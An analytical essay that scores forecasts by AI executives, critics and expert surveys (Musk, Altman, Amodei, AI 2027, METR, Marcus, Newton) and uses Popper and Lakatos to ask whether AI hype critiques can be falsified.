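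In 2025 Musk said Tesla would start an unsupervised service in Austin on 22 June, with nobody in the cars. The service opened that day, but with safety drivers.

The million driverless taxis that Musk predicted are six years overdue. Brooks predicted that driverless taxis would let riders choose their stops about eight years later than they did, but he was much closer than Musk on how fast the taxis would spread.

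Keenable's list includes only predictions that missed, so it can't show how often Musk is right. A search tool assembled the list from thousands of web pages in about eight minutes.

### Altman on agents and Amodei on code

In *Reflections*, a January 2025 blog post, Sam Altman wrote that the first AI agents may "join the workforce" that year and "materially change the output of companies". Agents are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Because Altman wrote "may", almost no outcome could prove him wrong, but a manager would have expected agents to make a visible difference to ordinary firms by the end of 2025.

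AI agents did not catch on as quickly as enthusiasts had predicted. According to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026), the agentic web browsers from OpenAI and Perplexity struggled to attract users, and a checkout agent that OpenAI tried with Walmart gave underwhelming results. Walmart did better with a chatbot inside its own app. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later conceded that AI was spreading slowly.

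Altman's statement was wrong about companies in general but right about one occupation, programming. By September 2025, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was earning at a rate of more than $500 million a year, and its use had grown more than tenfold in three months.

Dario Amodei made a more exact forecast on 10 March 2025, when he said that AI would be writing "90 percent of the code" within "three to six months". That put the deadline in September 2025, but he didn't say whose code he meant or how to count it. According to Keenable, the highest public figures for AI's share of code at large technology companies are 25–30%. A yearly review of forecasts, *2025 in AI predictions*, judges the claim false "in the relevant sense", on the grounds that counting lines of code measures the wrong thing.

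Anthropic's figures are higher but inconsistent. In January 2026 Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code, said AI was generating "pretty much 100%" of the company's code, but the company later reported that the AI-generated share of its merged code was just over 80% in May. The two figures may cover different code. If the later one is the better measure, Amodei's own company was probably still short of 90% eight months after his deadline.

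He was wrong, but by perhaps a year or two at the leading companies. *The AI Con* would have misled readers by much more.

Amodei made a bolder claim at Davos in January 2026, when he said the industry was six to twelve months from AI that handles most software engineering from start to finish. That would include deciding what to build and delivering it, the two thirds of the job that Narayanan thinks AI has barely affected. The twelve months end in January 2027.

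### Where the overconfidence comes from

Narayanan and Kapoor offered an explanation in a 2022 post, *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident*, on the blog now called AI as Normal Technology. They accept that any field has selfish reasons to hype itself, but think many researchers sincerely believe their own forecasts.

One reason is a belief that Narayanan and Kapoor call the field's central dogma, that a new problem needs only new training examples. Researchers who believe this pay little attention to the differences between recognising a face and predicting a crime. They also tend to treat doctors or social workers as data labellers and so never learn what else those jobs involve, and Narayanan and Kapoor compare them to an inventor of the typewriter who announces the end of writers.

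Experience also adds to enthusiasts' confidence. Machine learning found its first big markets in advertising and product recommendations, where mistakes do almost no harm. In other fields, engineers expect five or ten years between a successful prototype and a mass-market product. Neural-network researchers also spent decades hearing that their methods could not do certain things, then did them, so they now dismiss doubters as outsiders who will soon be proved wrong.

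This explains mistakes about deployment very well, and Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists is a nearly perfect example. It explains predictions about capability less well. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that talk of AGI had "lost touch with reality", and they doubted that past success against sceptics was much evidence about the future. But a researcher who had learned to distrust claims that "neural networks can't do that" would have correctly rejected Marcus's 2022 claim that deep learning was hitting a wall.

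Overconfidence about AI is also older than deep learning. In a study of early forecasts for the funder Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser (2016) concluded that hype about human-level machines peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that the boom of the early 1980s was mostly about narrow commercial programs. Some early forecasts were as bad as people remember. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty.

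Other forecasts have been exaggerated in the retelling. In 1970 Life magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another pioneer, as saying that a machine with average human intelligence would exist in "three to eight years". Minsky vehemently denied saying it, and the article carelessly called Alan Turing "Ronald". Keenable's list still includes the quote as a failed forecast.

Ordinary specialists were more careful than the famous ones, so judging the field by its most quotable members makes it seem more foolish than it was. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, only 27% expected human-level machines within 20 years, while 42% thought they would take more than 50.

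### Forecasters on what AI would be able to do

In the best-documented recent test, AI Digest asked 421 people to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median answers with the actual outcomes.

| Question | Median forecast | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine-learning problems (1 = human experts' baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
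| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified: real software problems | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity competitions | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasters did well on the benchmarks, where two of their forecasts were nearly exact, one was too high and two were too low. They did worse beyond the benchmarks. Revenue was almost double what they expected, even though half of them thought machines would be able to do every human job by 2030. Their revenue forecast was low partly because the survey gave them an out-of-date starting figure. But even if they had started from the correct figure and assumed that revenue would triple, their forecast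 would have been only $19.2 billion.

The survey's median forecaster also gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' cybersecurity risk, 65% for the risk from their autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three. The Brier score for those medians is (0.16 + 0.1225 + 0.49) / 3 = 0.26, about what someone would get by answering 50% every time. Three questions are too few to judge anybody, but they show that a forecaster can predict test scores well without knowing what the scores will lead to.

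Established experts have expected slower progress. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists, people from industry and "superforecasters", who have unusually good records in forecasting contests. Its late 2025 survey included a question about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best AI system to score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% after the survey closed.

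That looks like an error of about five years, but the set of problems changes over time and a later set may be harder. A reader also pointed out under the post that the hard section had only 15 programming problems. Earlier models had solved three of them in total, with no model solving more than one, and GPT-5.2 solved five. The experts' 14% is about two problems out of 15, so they were off by about three.

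The direction of the mistake is more informative than its size because it keeps recurring. The institute had already found that specialists and superforecasters underestimated progress on three older benchmarks. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts "fall far short" of what the heads of AI companies say about imminent superintelligence.

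During 2022, forecasters on Metaculus moved their median date for a "weakly general" AI system, one that passes a short list of demanding tests, from the early 2040s to the late 2020s. The question is still open, so nobody can score either date yet, but the dates are more than ten years apart, so at least one of them must be badly wrong.

### AI 2027, behind schedule and then ahead of it

Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and their colleagues at the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research in 2027 and soon become superintelligent. The scenario includes many numbers so that people can check it.

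The AI Futures Project graded its own scenario, AI 2027, in February 2026. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) put progress on the measurable predictions at about 65% of the predicted pace. The worst miss was on SWE-bench Verified. The scenario had the best score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%, less than a fifth of the expected gain. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion. The project averaged the results by category because almost half of the predictions concern computing power; counting every prediction equally would have given 75%. By July, its estimate of the pace had also risen to about 75%.

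In February the forecasters expected AI to take over AI research later than in the scenario. In April Kokotajlo moved his median date for an AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the shorter timelines to unexpectedly fast progress in coding agents. In August the group moved its dates slightly earlier again (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

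The largest change followed METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR spent 11 weeks studying how much Anthropic's own AI was speeding up the company's research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on a broad capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thought AI was responsible for most of the acceleration by October 2026.

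Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that, if METR was right, AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months earlier than in *AI 2027*. In August, the chance of that much acceleration by November had been less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's model, the most aggressive in the group. Everyone in the group now expects an AI that outperforms the best human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down.

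Other specialists had also expected less. Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt, who studies AI risk at Redwood Research, had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Zvi thinks the specialists should have listened to the companies, since six weeks before METR's report Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 times.

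The evidence behind the new dates is hard for outsiders to check. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, and METR says much of that material can be interpreted in several ways. The technology writer Ramez Naam adds that some of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with competitors, and that economists have traced much of it to higher spending.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam also makes a broader case against these forecasts, using figures that OpenAI and Google have released about work inside their own companies. AI systems there succeed 80% of the time on tasks that would take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI, by his adjusted estimate, or nine minutes at Google. *AI 2027* implied tasks more than 100 times as long. Closing a hundredfold gap would take about seven doublings, or 28 months if task length doubled every four months, but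 Naam finds that the OpenAI figure grew far more slowly than that between June and October.

Naam and METR could both be right. A researcher who hands dozens of 15-minute jobs a day to AI may work much faster, even though no single job is long. If so, *AI 2027* overestimated the length of tasks AI could do and underestimated how much AI would speed up research, so no single percentage can describe its record.

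### Who was early and who was late

A common summary is that enthusiasts expected AI to be deployed sooner than it was, while critics and many experts expected its capabilities to arrive later than they did. Musk, Altman, Amodei and Hinton fit the description of the enthusiasts, and Collins, Bender and Koller, Marcus and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel fit that of the critics and experts. The summary has several exceptions.

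Enthusiasts also often predicted capabilities too early. Musk, for example, wrongly predicted that AI would be smarter than any single person by the end of 2025. *2025 in AI predictions* evaluates 12 forecasts about that year. Ten failed, nine of them because they overestimated progress. The only one it marks as correct without qualification is Gary Marcus's prediction that no single system would manage more than four of the tasks in his bet with Brundage. However, the list is a convenience sample, and people who publish striking forecasts for the next twelve months mostly expect large changes.

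Critics also predicted failure too early. Floridi's forecast of an AI winter and the claim that the AI bubble was deflating in 2024 were the same kind of mistake as Musk's forecast of a million robotaxis, since in each case someone expected a large change too soon. Brooks, however, predicted that door-to-door driverless taxis would be deployed later than they were.

Not every enthusiast was wrong. In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, the investor Leopold Aschenbrenner forecast AGI by 2027. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) finds three of his main predictions on track, one clearly wrong (that open-source models would fade), two open and two too early to grade.

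Revenue is the hardest exception to explain, because it is a measure of deployment, yet even very bullish forecasters expected it to grow more slowly than it did. This is probably because a few groups of heavy users, above all programmers, can pay AI companies a great deal while most firms carry on as before. Enthusiasts consistently expected progress too soon only where many organisations had to change how they worked, or where a machine had to operate on public streets. That is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor predicted, and their argument about diffusion was more accurate on this point than the enthusiasts' forecasts.

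### Dates, probabilities and a missing study

How much people can learn from a failed prediction depends on how precisely it was stated. Musk gave a number and a date, so his error is plain. Amodei gave both but didn't say how to measure the result, so people still argue about how wrong he was. Most critics gave neither a number nor a date, although Brooks gave dates and Marcus made bets. Critics aren't the only people who have made vague predictions. In 1977 the AI pioneer John McCarthy said that human-level AI would take "five to 500 years", a range too wide for anyone alive at the time to prove wrong.

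A stated probability can be inaccurate, as Kokotajlo's 4% was, but it lets readers see the error. Sometimes a forecaster has to assign the probability to an enthusiast's prediction. Anthropic has said it expects "powerful AI", with abilities like a Nobel laureate's in most fields, by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027* had to define the claim more precisely before giving it a chance of about 6%. That forecast will have a Brier score of 0.004 if no such AI appears by then, and 0.88 if it does. Anthropic stated no probability, so its prediction can't be scored in the same way.

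No published study seems to have scored hype critics and enthusiasts on the same questions. The AI Digest survey comes closest. Respondents who expected machines to match humans at everything by 2030 did slightly worse than those who expected this later, but the difference could easily be chance. However, 90% of respondents expected such machines by 2040, so even the more cautious group contained few people who would call AI hype. The bet between Marcus and Brundage puts a critic and an optimist on the same questions, but it involves only two people and ten tasks.

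A better study would recruit a few dozen people from each side and ask them all for probabilities on the same questions before the outcomes are known. Some of the questions should be about what AI can do, and others about how many firms or cities use it.

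## Whether a hype critique can be shown to be wrong

A study that put the same questions to critics and enthusiasts would work only if the critics made claims that some result could contradict. In several cases, a critic had an explanation ready when a result went against their view. Some of these explanations were reasonable and others were excuses, and the philosophers of science Karl Popper and Imre Lakatos offered ways to tell them apart.

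### What Popper and Lakatos asked of a theory

Popper held that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would show it to be false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* repeats his example of two men, one who pushes a child into the water to drown it and one who dives in to save it. A follower of Freud can explain the drowning by a repressed desire, and the rescue by the same desire turned to a better purpose. Because the theory fits both acts, it can't be used to predict which will happen. Einstein's theory, by contrast, implied a different shift in the apparent positions of stars near the sun than Newton's did, so Arthur Eddington's observations of the 1919 eclipse could have contradicted it.

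Popper thought untestable ideas could still be meaningful. Copernicus's theory that the earth goes round the sun made no testable predictions at first, but astronomers later found ways to check it. A verdict of "not scorable" therefore means only that nobody can yet use the critique to work out what will happen.

Popper also let scientists rescue a theory, provided the rescue led to new tests. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's laws predicted, astronomers kept the laws and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it. They could then work out where to look, and in 1846 they found Neptune. Popper thought Marxists had done the opposite. When capitalism failed to collapse, they could blame counter-revolutionaries without saying what those people had done or what would happen next.

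Lakatos, Popper's colleague at the London School of Economics, thought even this was too strict. In his radio talk *Science and Pseudoscience* (1973), he said that scientists "have thick skins" and regularly keep theories that the facts contradict. He proposed judging a whole research programme over time. A programme has a hard core of ideas that its supporters refuse to give up, surrounded by a "protective belt" of assumptions that they change when predictions fail. It is progressive if the changes lead to surprising predictions, some of which come true, and degenerating if they only explain what people already know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* points out that a prediction counts in a programme's favour only if neither rival theories nor common sense would have led to it.

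In Lakatos's terms, the hard core of AI hype critique is roughly that promoters claim more than the evidence supports because they gain by it. The protective belt consists of claims about particular limits, such as what deep learning or text alone can't do. By his standard, a critic may replace a limit that machines have passed, but the new one has to imply something that enthusiasts don't already expect.

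Collins and Thorne have begun an experiment that shows how hard it is to prove a hype critique wrong. In April 2025 they asked a panel of language models whether vaccines cause autism, and all the models answered no. A new US government research effort may change what people write on the subject, so they plan to keep asking to see whether the models' answers change too. A change would fit their theory that models reflect human writing. But engineers who think models can reason also expect human writing to influence the answers, so a change would hardly favour either side.

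Lakatos thought it honest to stay with a degenerating research programme as long as its supporters kept the record public, because it might recover. Astronomers took almost three centuries to detect the shifts in the stars that Copernicus's theory implied. Neural networks recovered after decades of disappointment, and Marcus, who has criticised them in public since 1992, could likewise still turn out to be right about their ultimate limits. But someone deciding what to buy or fund this year can't wait that long to find out.

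### Four ways of escaping refutation

A critic can leave out the date, as Zitron eventually did. This is legitimate when the critic knows what would cause an event but not when the cause will arrive. An engineer may not know when a 40-tonne lorry will cross a cracked bridge, but she can still say that the bridge will fail under that weight. A critic of AI finance could similarly say that if lenders stop refinancing data centres, spending will fall by half within a year. A forecast with neither a date nor a condition can't be shown to be wrong. Saying "soon" is worse than giving no timing, because the critic is urging people to act now but can wait indefinitely for the event.

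A critic can also redefine the achievement. Brooks did this when he said that Waymo's taxis weren't really driverless because remote staff helped them. A redefinition is fair if the original promise included what is missing. By his account, companies had promised cars that needed no such help, so his complaint about them is fair. But he didn't mention remote help in his own prediction, so he can't use it to defend that prediction. Marcus made a fairer point in *Casey (Newton) Strikes Out*, a post from December 2024, when he wrote that 97% of the world still had no driverless cars. Executives had promised large numbers of them within a few years, so the promise covered how widely the cars would spread.

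Critics can also avoid being shown wrong by crediting a machine's success to something else. Collins and Thorne, for example, attributed ChatGPT's progress on the Monty Hall puzzle to what people had written about it. Such explanations are often right. Marcus told the technology journalist Casey Newton that models often solve the exact examples he has published "but miss slight variations", according to Platformer's *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*. The explanation is legitimate if the critic says how the machine would do without the human help, because someone can then remove that help and check. It becomes an excuse if the critic attributes every success to people and every failure to the machine.

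The last way a critic can avoid being shown wrong is to make a claim about what a system really is instead of what it does. In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, an octopus could answer every message correctly and still, by their definition, understand nothing. Such questions can matter in their own right, just as a buyer may care whether a painting is a Vermeer or a perfect copy. But proving that the painting is a copy doesn't show that it will look wrong on the wall. A critic may likewise insist that a model understands nothing, no matter what it does, but can't then use that claim to predict that the model will fail at a particular job.

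### The defence that critique was never forecasting

Critics can reply that this misreads their work. They can say that calling a claim hype means judging whether the person who made it had enough evidence at the time, and asking who gained when others believed it. If a dealer tells a customer that a used car has passed an inspection when nobody has inspected it, the dealer had no grounds for the claim and got a better price because of it, even if the car runs perfectly for ten years. By the same reasoning, a company that said in 2023, without testing, that its software could do a lawyer's research was hyping the software, even if the 2026 version can do it.

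Hype can also do harm whether or not the technology eventually works. An article on the website of 4S, the Society for Social Studies of Science, notes that excitement about innovations attracts resources, pressures people to respond faster, clouds their judgement and hides who holds power. If a hospital cuts nursing posts to pay for a promised system, that year's patients lose out even if the system works five years later.

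Scholars of science and technology have described their work as studying the present rather than predicting the future. Brown and Michael wanted to study how people use claims about the future, without making such claims themselves. Collins and Thorne say that analysts "have to work with what they have", and that if they accepted the industry's claims about what is coming, they would have to give up and wait. This is a fair description of a scholar's job, since nobody can examine a machine that doesn't exist yet.

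A critique of this kind can still be shown to be wrong, because the evidence available at the time is on record. For example, when Marcus doubted in 2022 that larger models would keep improving, people who disagreed could cite OpenAI's published scaling laws, so they weren't relying on salesmanship alone.

Track records also matter, because a group whose claims look unsupported to outsiders but keep coming true probably has evidence that the outsiders lack. Anthropic had an interest in saying that its AI was speeding up its research, but six weeks later METR's independent assessment broadly supported the company's estimate. Outsiders have no such reason to trust Musk's claims about robotaxis, given his record on them.

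The defence also treats who gains from a claim and whether the claim is well supported as one question, though they need different evidence. *Deflating "Hype" Won't Save Us*, which is itself critical of the industry, complains that the word "hype" mixes up technical issues with social, political and economic ones. Showing who gains from a claim gives a good reason to check it, but doesn't show that it lacks support, because a company can profit from a claim that is true and well tested.

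### When criticism turns into advice

Scholars who say they aren't forecasting sometimes do it anyway. In *Technological failures, controversies and the myth of AI*, Ballatore and Natale (2023) say they are agnostic about whether machines with general, human-level intelligence are possible. But in their conclusion they forecast, without giving a date, that hopes of building such machines "are still likely to be disappointed".

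Advice almost always depends on a forecast as well. A critic can say that a claim lacks evidence without predicting anything, but telling a school, firm or government to ignore a technology, stop funding it or make no plans for it assumes something about its future. This is true even of Vinsel's advice, summarised by NEPC, that scholars should not study technologies that are hardly in use. Studying a classroom tool early is a waste if it never catches on. But if the tool reaches most schools in two years, a scholar who waits until then to start a three-year study will publish too late to influence how schools adopt it.

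Critics can answer that some advice depends only on the present. For example, a hospital should stop relying on a model that misses most cases of sepsis, whatever the next version may do. They can add that enthusiasts' advice also depends on forecasts, usually bolder ones, and that people asking for money should have to justify the request. These points are right, but critics still have to say how sure they are, and how sure they need to be depends on how serious a mistake would be.

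Suppose preparing for a technology costs $1 million and would prevent a $30 million loss if the technology arrives. Preparing is worth the money if the chance of arrival is above 1/30, or about 3%. Someone who advises against preparing has to be about 97% sure that the technology isn't coming. Advising a firm to wait a year before buying software takes much less confidence, because the firm can reverse that decision at little cost.

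### Casey Newton and Gary Marcus

Critics of AI hype and their opponents argued over this publicly in December 2024. After attending an AI conference in Berkeley, Casey Newton, who writes Platformer, divided AI's critics into two camps. He wrote that outsiders mostly thought AI "is fake and sucks", while people who built or studied it thought it was real and dangerous. He agreed with the insiders. He said the outsiders believed that language models merely predict text, that making them larger was bringing smaller gains, that these limits were permanent and that the investment would probably never pay off. He associated this view with Gary Marcus and called it a phony comfort, because people who expected AI to go away wouldn't plan for what it might do.

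Newton's evidence that AI was real included ChatGPT's 300 million weekly users, the $250 billion that technology companies planned to spend on infrastructure the next year, and uses such as piecing together fragments of the Epic of Gilgamesh. The number of users shows that many people found ChatGPT worth using, but the spending shows only what companies believed, and Newton admitted that investors sometimes get a whole sector wrong. None of this evidence shows how far the models could improve.

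Marcus, in *Hard-forked! Casey Newton's distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, replied that this wasn't his view. He expected AGI to come, but not soon, and he thought language models would survive as one tool among many. He also thought they were already dangerous, because a system that gets facts wrong can still produce propaganda. He would bet a lot that progress in language models was slowing. But he wrote that even a 5% chance he was wrong was reason enough to start preparing, because a global treaty might take a decade. He and Newton largely agreed on what governments should do.

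Other critics rejected Newton's division. In *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate*, Karpf thought that AI was real and the hype manufactured. Benjamin Riley argued in *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?* that Newton had misunderstood who the sceptics were and what they believed. Riley proposed at least nine groups, according to Willison (2024), a programmer whom Riley listed among the technical sceptics. Newton's label can't be used for scoring because "fake and sucks" doesn't specify an outcome, and the one critic he tied it to didn't hold that view.

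Marcus's own claim of diminishing returns can be tested. In his second reply to Newton, he said he meant that current gains were smaller than those of 2020 to 2022. One of his examples was that Google's Gemini 2 had beaten its predecessor by only 35.1 to 34.3 on one benchmark. Taken as a forecast, the claim was wrong, because progress on Epoch AI's index then sped up. Marcus had also told Newton that any improvement in generative AI would probably come from something beyond more data and computing power. Reasoning training fits that description, but OpenAI was already selling a reasoning model when he said this.

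Newton took less of a risk, because hardly any outcome could have proved him wrong. He wrote that nobody knew whether language models would achieve superintelligence, and he asked people to plan in case scaling continued to work.

Marcus also listed warnings that he thought had come true. He says that in 2022 he predicted deaths linked to chatbots, including suicides, and the first came in 2023. This prediction is specific and serious, although it is hard to establish that a chatbot caused a death. His 2016 warning that driverless cars would "endlessly" meet unusual situations was much safer, because it could not be shown wrong by any date. He also admitted that programs had beaten the Winograd schemas sooner than he had imagined, which is the kind of public record Lakatos wanted.

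The system a critic tests also matters. A later post, *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*, criticizes Marcus for using the free version of ChatGPT, with a model from May 2024, and drawing conclusions about AGI from its mistakes. Testing the free version is a fair way to judge what most of the public gets, but a claim about the limits of the technology requires testing the best model available.

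### Warnings that change what happens

A warning can look wrong because people acted on it. Suppose critics predict that a benefits agency's fraud software will accuse thousands of innocent people, and the agency responds by dropping the software. The prediction then seems to have failed, because nobody is falsely accused. Critics can avoid this by stating a condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the economist Thomas Piketty, who expects inequality to grow under capitalism unless something unexpected happens or people decide to act. Similarly, if critics say that the software will accuse thousands of people "if the agency keeps it", dropping it leaves their forecast untested. But they have to state the condition beforehand. Otherwise they could call every false alarm a success.

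To show that a warning prevented harm, critics would need records in which an agency gives their criticism as its reason for dropping the software, and a comparison with similar agencies that kept it, to see whether the harm happened there. Epic's first sepsis model comes closest to providing such a comparison. Epic released a new version after researchers published the model's failures, but many hospitals kept using the original. Comparing missed cases at those hospitals and at ones that switched would show how much the criticism had helped. Much of the credit would go to the researchers who measured the model's performance, rather than to people who had called medical AI hype.

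Critics doubt that they have much influence. Disconnect's *Dismissing critics has “real and dangerous” consequences* complains that the industry and the press often exclude them until a technology's harms are too obvious to ignore, and sometimes until it is too late to reverse them. If that is true, few warnings can have prevented the harm they predicted. There is also no sign that companies began to promise less, which weakens any argument that talk of an AI winter prevented one by making them more cautious in their promises.

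Ballatore and Natale suggest that criticism may have helped AI. They argue that the dispute over whether a machine can think has kept the idea of a thinking machine in public view since the 1950s. Magazines such as Scientific American printed critics alongside enthusiasts even when optimism was high. Nobody can settle the question, so it keeps coming back in new forms. Ballatore and Natale compare this with parapsychology, the study of supposed psychic powers, where the sociologist David Hess thought controversy was essential to the field's existence. The dispute over AI continues. Read, in *The A.I. backlash backlash*, describes a backlash against AI hype that had begun to provoke its own backlash, and he mentions Newton's essay as an example.

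This history shows that controversy and public attention occurred together, but not that controversy kept AI going, since people also argue more about things that already interest them. The theory that controversy sustains AI is also hard to refute, because Ballatore and Natale think that AI's failures and successes both keep the idea of AI alive. Their comparison with parapsychology suggests a limit to the theory, since decades of argument have kept that field going without bringing it anything like AI's funding. Products that people pay for better explain the investment in AI since 2022. A proper test would compare technologies that began with similar enthusiasm but met different amounts of criticism, and see which lasted longer.

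### Three critiques as dated predictions

Most of the critiques in the cases could be tested if they included a date, a measure and a threshold. The critics didn't propose the numbers below, and they might reasonably prefer others.

| Critique | Dated prediction | Measure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The AI bubble will probably follow the pattern of earlier ones (Floridi, 2024) | There is a 70% chance that AI shares will fall to half their peak by the end of 2028 and still be at least a third below it two years later | The average share price change of 20 AI companies, chosen now |
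| Models fail on new kinds of questions that nobody has discussed in writing (Collins and Thorne, 2026) | On 1 December 2027, the best publicly available model will notice the twist in at least 15 fewer of 50 new puzzles than a typical adult does | Unpublished puzzles, with markers who don't know whether a person or a model wrote each answer |
| "Pure" language models will still hallucinate in 2029 (Marcus) | In June 2029, the most widely used chatbot, with search and all its other tools on, will invent a fact in more than 10% of 300 short biographies | Two fact-checkers working separately, on people chosen at random from local newspapers |

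With a deadline and a probability of 0.7 in place of "probably", Floridi's forecast would have a Brier score of (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the crash came by the deadline and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it didn't.

In the version for Collins and Thorne, a model cannot have read the answer anywhere. If the model's score comes within 15 puzzles of the typical adult's, the prediction fails, regardless of how the model solved them.

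Marcus's prediction no longer depends on which systems count as "pure", because the chatbot can use all its usual tools in the test. An enthusiast who thinks engineers will have solved the problem by 2029 would expect a figure close to zero, so the two sides would predict different results.

Bender and Koller's claim about understanding isn't in the table. In 2020 they gave an addition problem as an example of a task that a system without understanding can't do, but GPT-3 solved it. They would have to name a new task before the claim could be included.
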